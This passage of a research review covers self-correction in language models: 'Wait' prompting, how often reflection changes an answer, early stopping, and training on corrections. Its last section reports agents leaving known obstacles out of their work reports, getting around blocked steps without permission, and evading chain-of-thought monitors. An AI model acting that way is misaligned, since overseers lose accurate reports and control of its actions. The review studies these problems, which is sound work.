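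Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the 14 ordinary models by 89.3% on average. The next table shows percentage accuracy when the error was in the model's own text, averaged over the three sources.

| Ordinary model | Unaided | After "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct mode | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
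| Qwen3-32B, direct mode | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, direct mode | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

For the Qwen models, the reasoning counterpart is the same model in thinking mode. In direct mode, these models still failed to correct most errors, so the training that produced self-correction in thinking mode had not produced it in short answers from the same weights.

One word can't supply missing knowledge of arithmetic, so the ordinary models must already have been able to fix most of these errors. The paper traces the failure to the models' fine-tuning data. In five common instruction datasets, the median example contains no words such as "wait", "but" or "hmm". In two datasets of reasoning-model output, the median counts are 30 and 170. The paper suggests that models learn in pretraining to associate these words with rechecking, and that fine-tuning on polished answers makes models unlikely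 to write them.

A second experiment changed the models' activations instead of the text. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it computed the average difference between the activations when the model processed a user's error and when it processed its own. Shifting the activations in the direction of this difference at the last token of the model's own error made the model correct itself more often. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so the word seems to work in another way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that earlier methods offer no formal explanation of why writing a token should make an error in it harder to detect.

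Adding "Wait" would help less in ordinary use than this result suggests, because every text in the test contained an error and the word had no chance to spoil a correct answer. The planted errors also make the blind spot look larger than it is. When the researcher took natural errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct most of the rest.

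### How often reflection changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 unaltered chains from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to mark every line that gave a candidate final answer. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of 426 marked answers. Kang and colleagues counted everything between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, and checked whether the answer had changed.

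More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points over the first candidate answer.

Even if only 2% of reflections are corrective, they can remove a large share of the errors, because most first candidates were right and a model may check the same answer several times. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 problems right at first and checks each answer three times. If the checks repair five of the 15 wrong answers and spoil none, only five of 300 reflections (1.7%) are corrective, but a third of the errors are gone. A check that confirms a right answer may still be useful, since the same check might have caught a wrong one. The recovery rate therefore measures a model's ability to correct itself better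 than the share of reflections that change an answer.

Kang and colleagues' definition also leaves out corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model miscalculates 4 · 6 · 8, notices, and only then works out a remainder, the repair counts towards first-answer accuracy. This helps reconcile their results with R1's near-complete recovery from planted errors, because those errors appeared in the first 100 tokens and could be fixed before the model reached any answer. It may also partly explain why they found less reflection on harder problems. The first candidate came later on those problems, so more of the checking may have come before it.

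Other studies measure the same behavior differently. *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a study of overthinking, locates the earliest passage containing the model's final answer. This shows how long the model continued after reaching that answer, but it misses any different answer before it. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B classified the steps in solutions to 500 MATH problems. Models were less confident in the first word of a reflection when the reflection affirmed earlier reasoning, which suggests a way to detect such reflections as they begin.

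### Stopping at the first answer

If most reflections change nothing, cutting them off could save time. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect a candidate answer as Qwen3-8B generated it, and stopped the reasoning there. In a second version, another small model determined from the question whether to allow up to three candidates. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the reduction in tokens in brackets.

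| Problems | Full reasoning | Stop at first candidate | Stop at first or third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1 | 77.9 (28.7%) | 79.6 (21.6%) |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 (23.2%) | 65.8 (21.7%) |
| AMC | 93.0 | 90.0 (36.5%) | 89.4 (34.1%) |
| MATH-500 | 97.4 | 94.4 (49.4%) | 96.0 (37.6%) |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2 | 76.9 (28.4%) | 78.4 (19.1%) |
| Average | 84.7 | 80.9 (29.9%) | 81.8 (24.5%) |

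Kang and colleagues describe the accuracy losses as modest, but stopping at the first candidate raised the average error rate from 15.3% to 19.1%, a relative increase of a quarter. On MATH-500, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Some of the loss may come from the detector mistaking an intermediate result for an answer. Even so, the later reflections improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy, though they used many tokens.

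### What training on reflections improves

Kang and colleagues also tested whether reflections in training data teach a model to repair its answers. They took correct chains that repeated the right answer more than six times, cut each at a candidate answer, from the first to the sixth, and had the model that wrote the chain finish it with a final answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version of the dataset, keeping every version at 28 million tokens.

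Models trained on chains with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflections for 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer chains expose a model to several ways to solve each problem. They had selected chains that kept returning to the right answer, so the models had few corrections to imitate.

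They next trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on chains written by Qwen3-8B. For each of about 6,000 problems, one chain corrected a wrong candidate and another only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of corrective chains in the training data from none to all. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong candidate with a right one 4.1% of the time when trained on no corrective chains and 3.6% when trained only on corrective chains. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 5.0% and 5.3%. As with the pairs of attempts in "Fine-tuning on examples of corrections", imitating another model's corrections didn't teach these models to correct their own mistakes.

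RL on final answers had a similar effect in models that already reasoned at length. It raised first-candidate accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7B model and 4.6 in a 32B model, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3. The two-state model from the section on prompting may explain why. Suppose the first candidate is right 80% of the time, the recovery rate is 20% and the harm rate is 1%. Raising first-candidate accuracy by one point then adds 0.79 points to final accuracy, while raising the recovery rate by one point adds only 0.2. If the first candidate were right only 30% of the time, the same rise in the recovery rate would add 0.7 points. An outcome reward therefore encourages correction most while the model is often wrong, and increasingly favors better first answers as the model improves. The small change in the gain from reflection also understates the progress in correction,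 because the trained models had fewer wrong answers left to fix.

### Where two-attempt training still adds something

These results weaken the case for training a separate second attempt on problems with checkable answers, at least when the model can reason at length. R1 repaired planted errors without such training, and its single reward did not lead to the exploits that SCoRe had to be designed to prevent. A second attempt would also start from a chain in which the model had already checked its answer.

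The case is stronger for models that have to answer briefly. Qwen3 recovered from its own errors in thinking mode but rarely did so in direct mode. SCoRe, CoCoS and PAG trained models that wrote comparatively short solutions, and none of the evidence above shows that outcome RL on long chains would have taught those models to correct themselves in short solutions.

Checking one's own chain is also different from judging an answer given in the prompt. In the self-critique fine-tuning study, a reasoning model did far worse on AIME problems after reading a weaker model's solutions than it did alone. Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B on arguments against its answers, which made it much better at keeping right answers but also made it reject more of the valid arguments.

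Dedicated training matters most when new information arrives between attempts. In the ORBIT experiments, training across episodes greatly improved Qwen3-8B's results in its third game of Mastermind, while reinforcement learning on single episodes made them worse.

### Repairing a mistake and reporting it

Agents that work for hours meet obstacles that rechecking can't remove. Suppose an agent has to update a sales report and the file for March is missing. It might solve the problem by finding the file elsewhere, estimate the March figures and say so, or estimate them and report only that the work is finished. The last two can produce the same spreadsheet, and a reward based only on the spreadsheet would score them equally.

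OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the main result was that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens. A model can therefore get better at finishing work while disclosing less about what went wrong. The omission tests measure disclosure, so a higher omission rate doesn't mean that the agents repaired fewer mistakes. The nearest evidence on repair comes from outside tests such as CCTU, where even the best model left many of its tool-use errors uncorrected.

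A model that persists in repairing a failure can also do more than the user wanted. In OpenAI's tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Getting around a blocked step without permission counts as recovery under an outcome reward, but the user may consider it a new mistake.

Outsiders may find it harder to settle such questions by reading an agent's reasoning. Mowshowitz, citing the system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.
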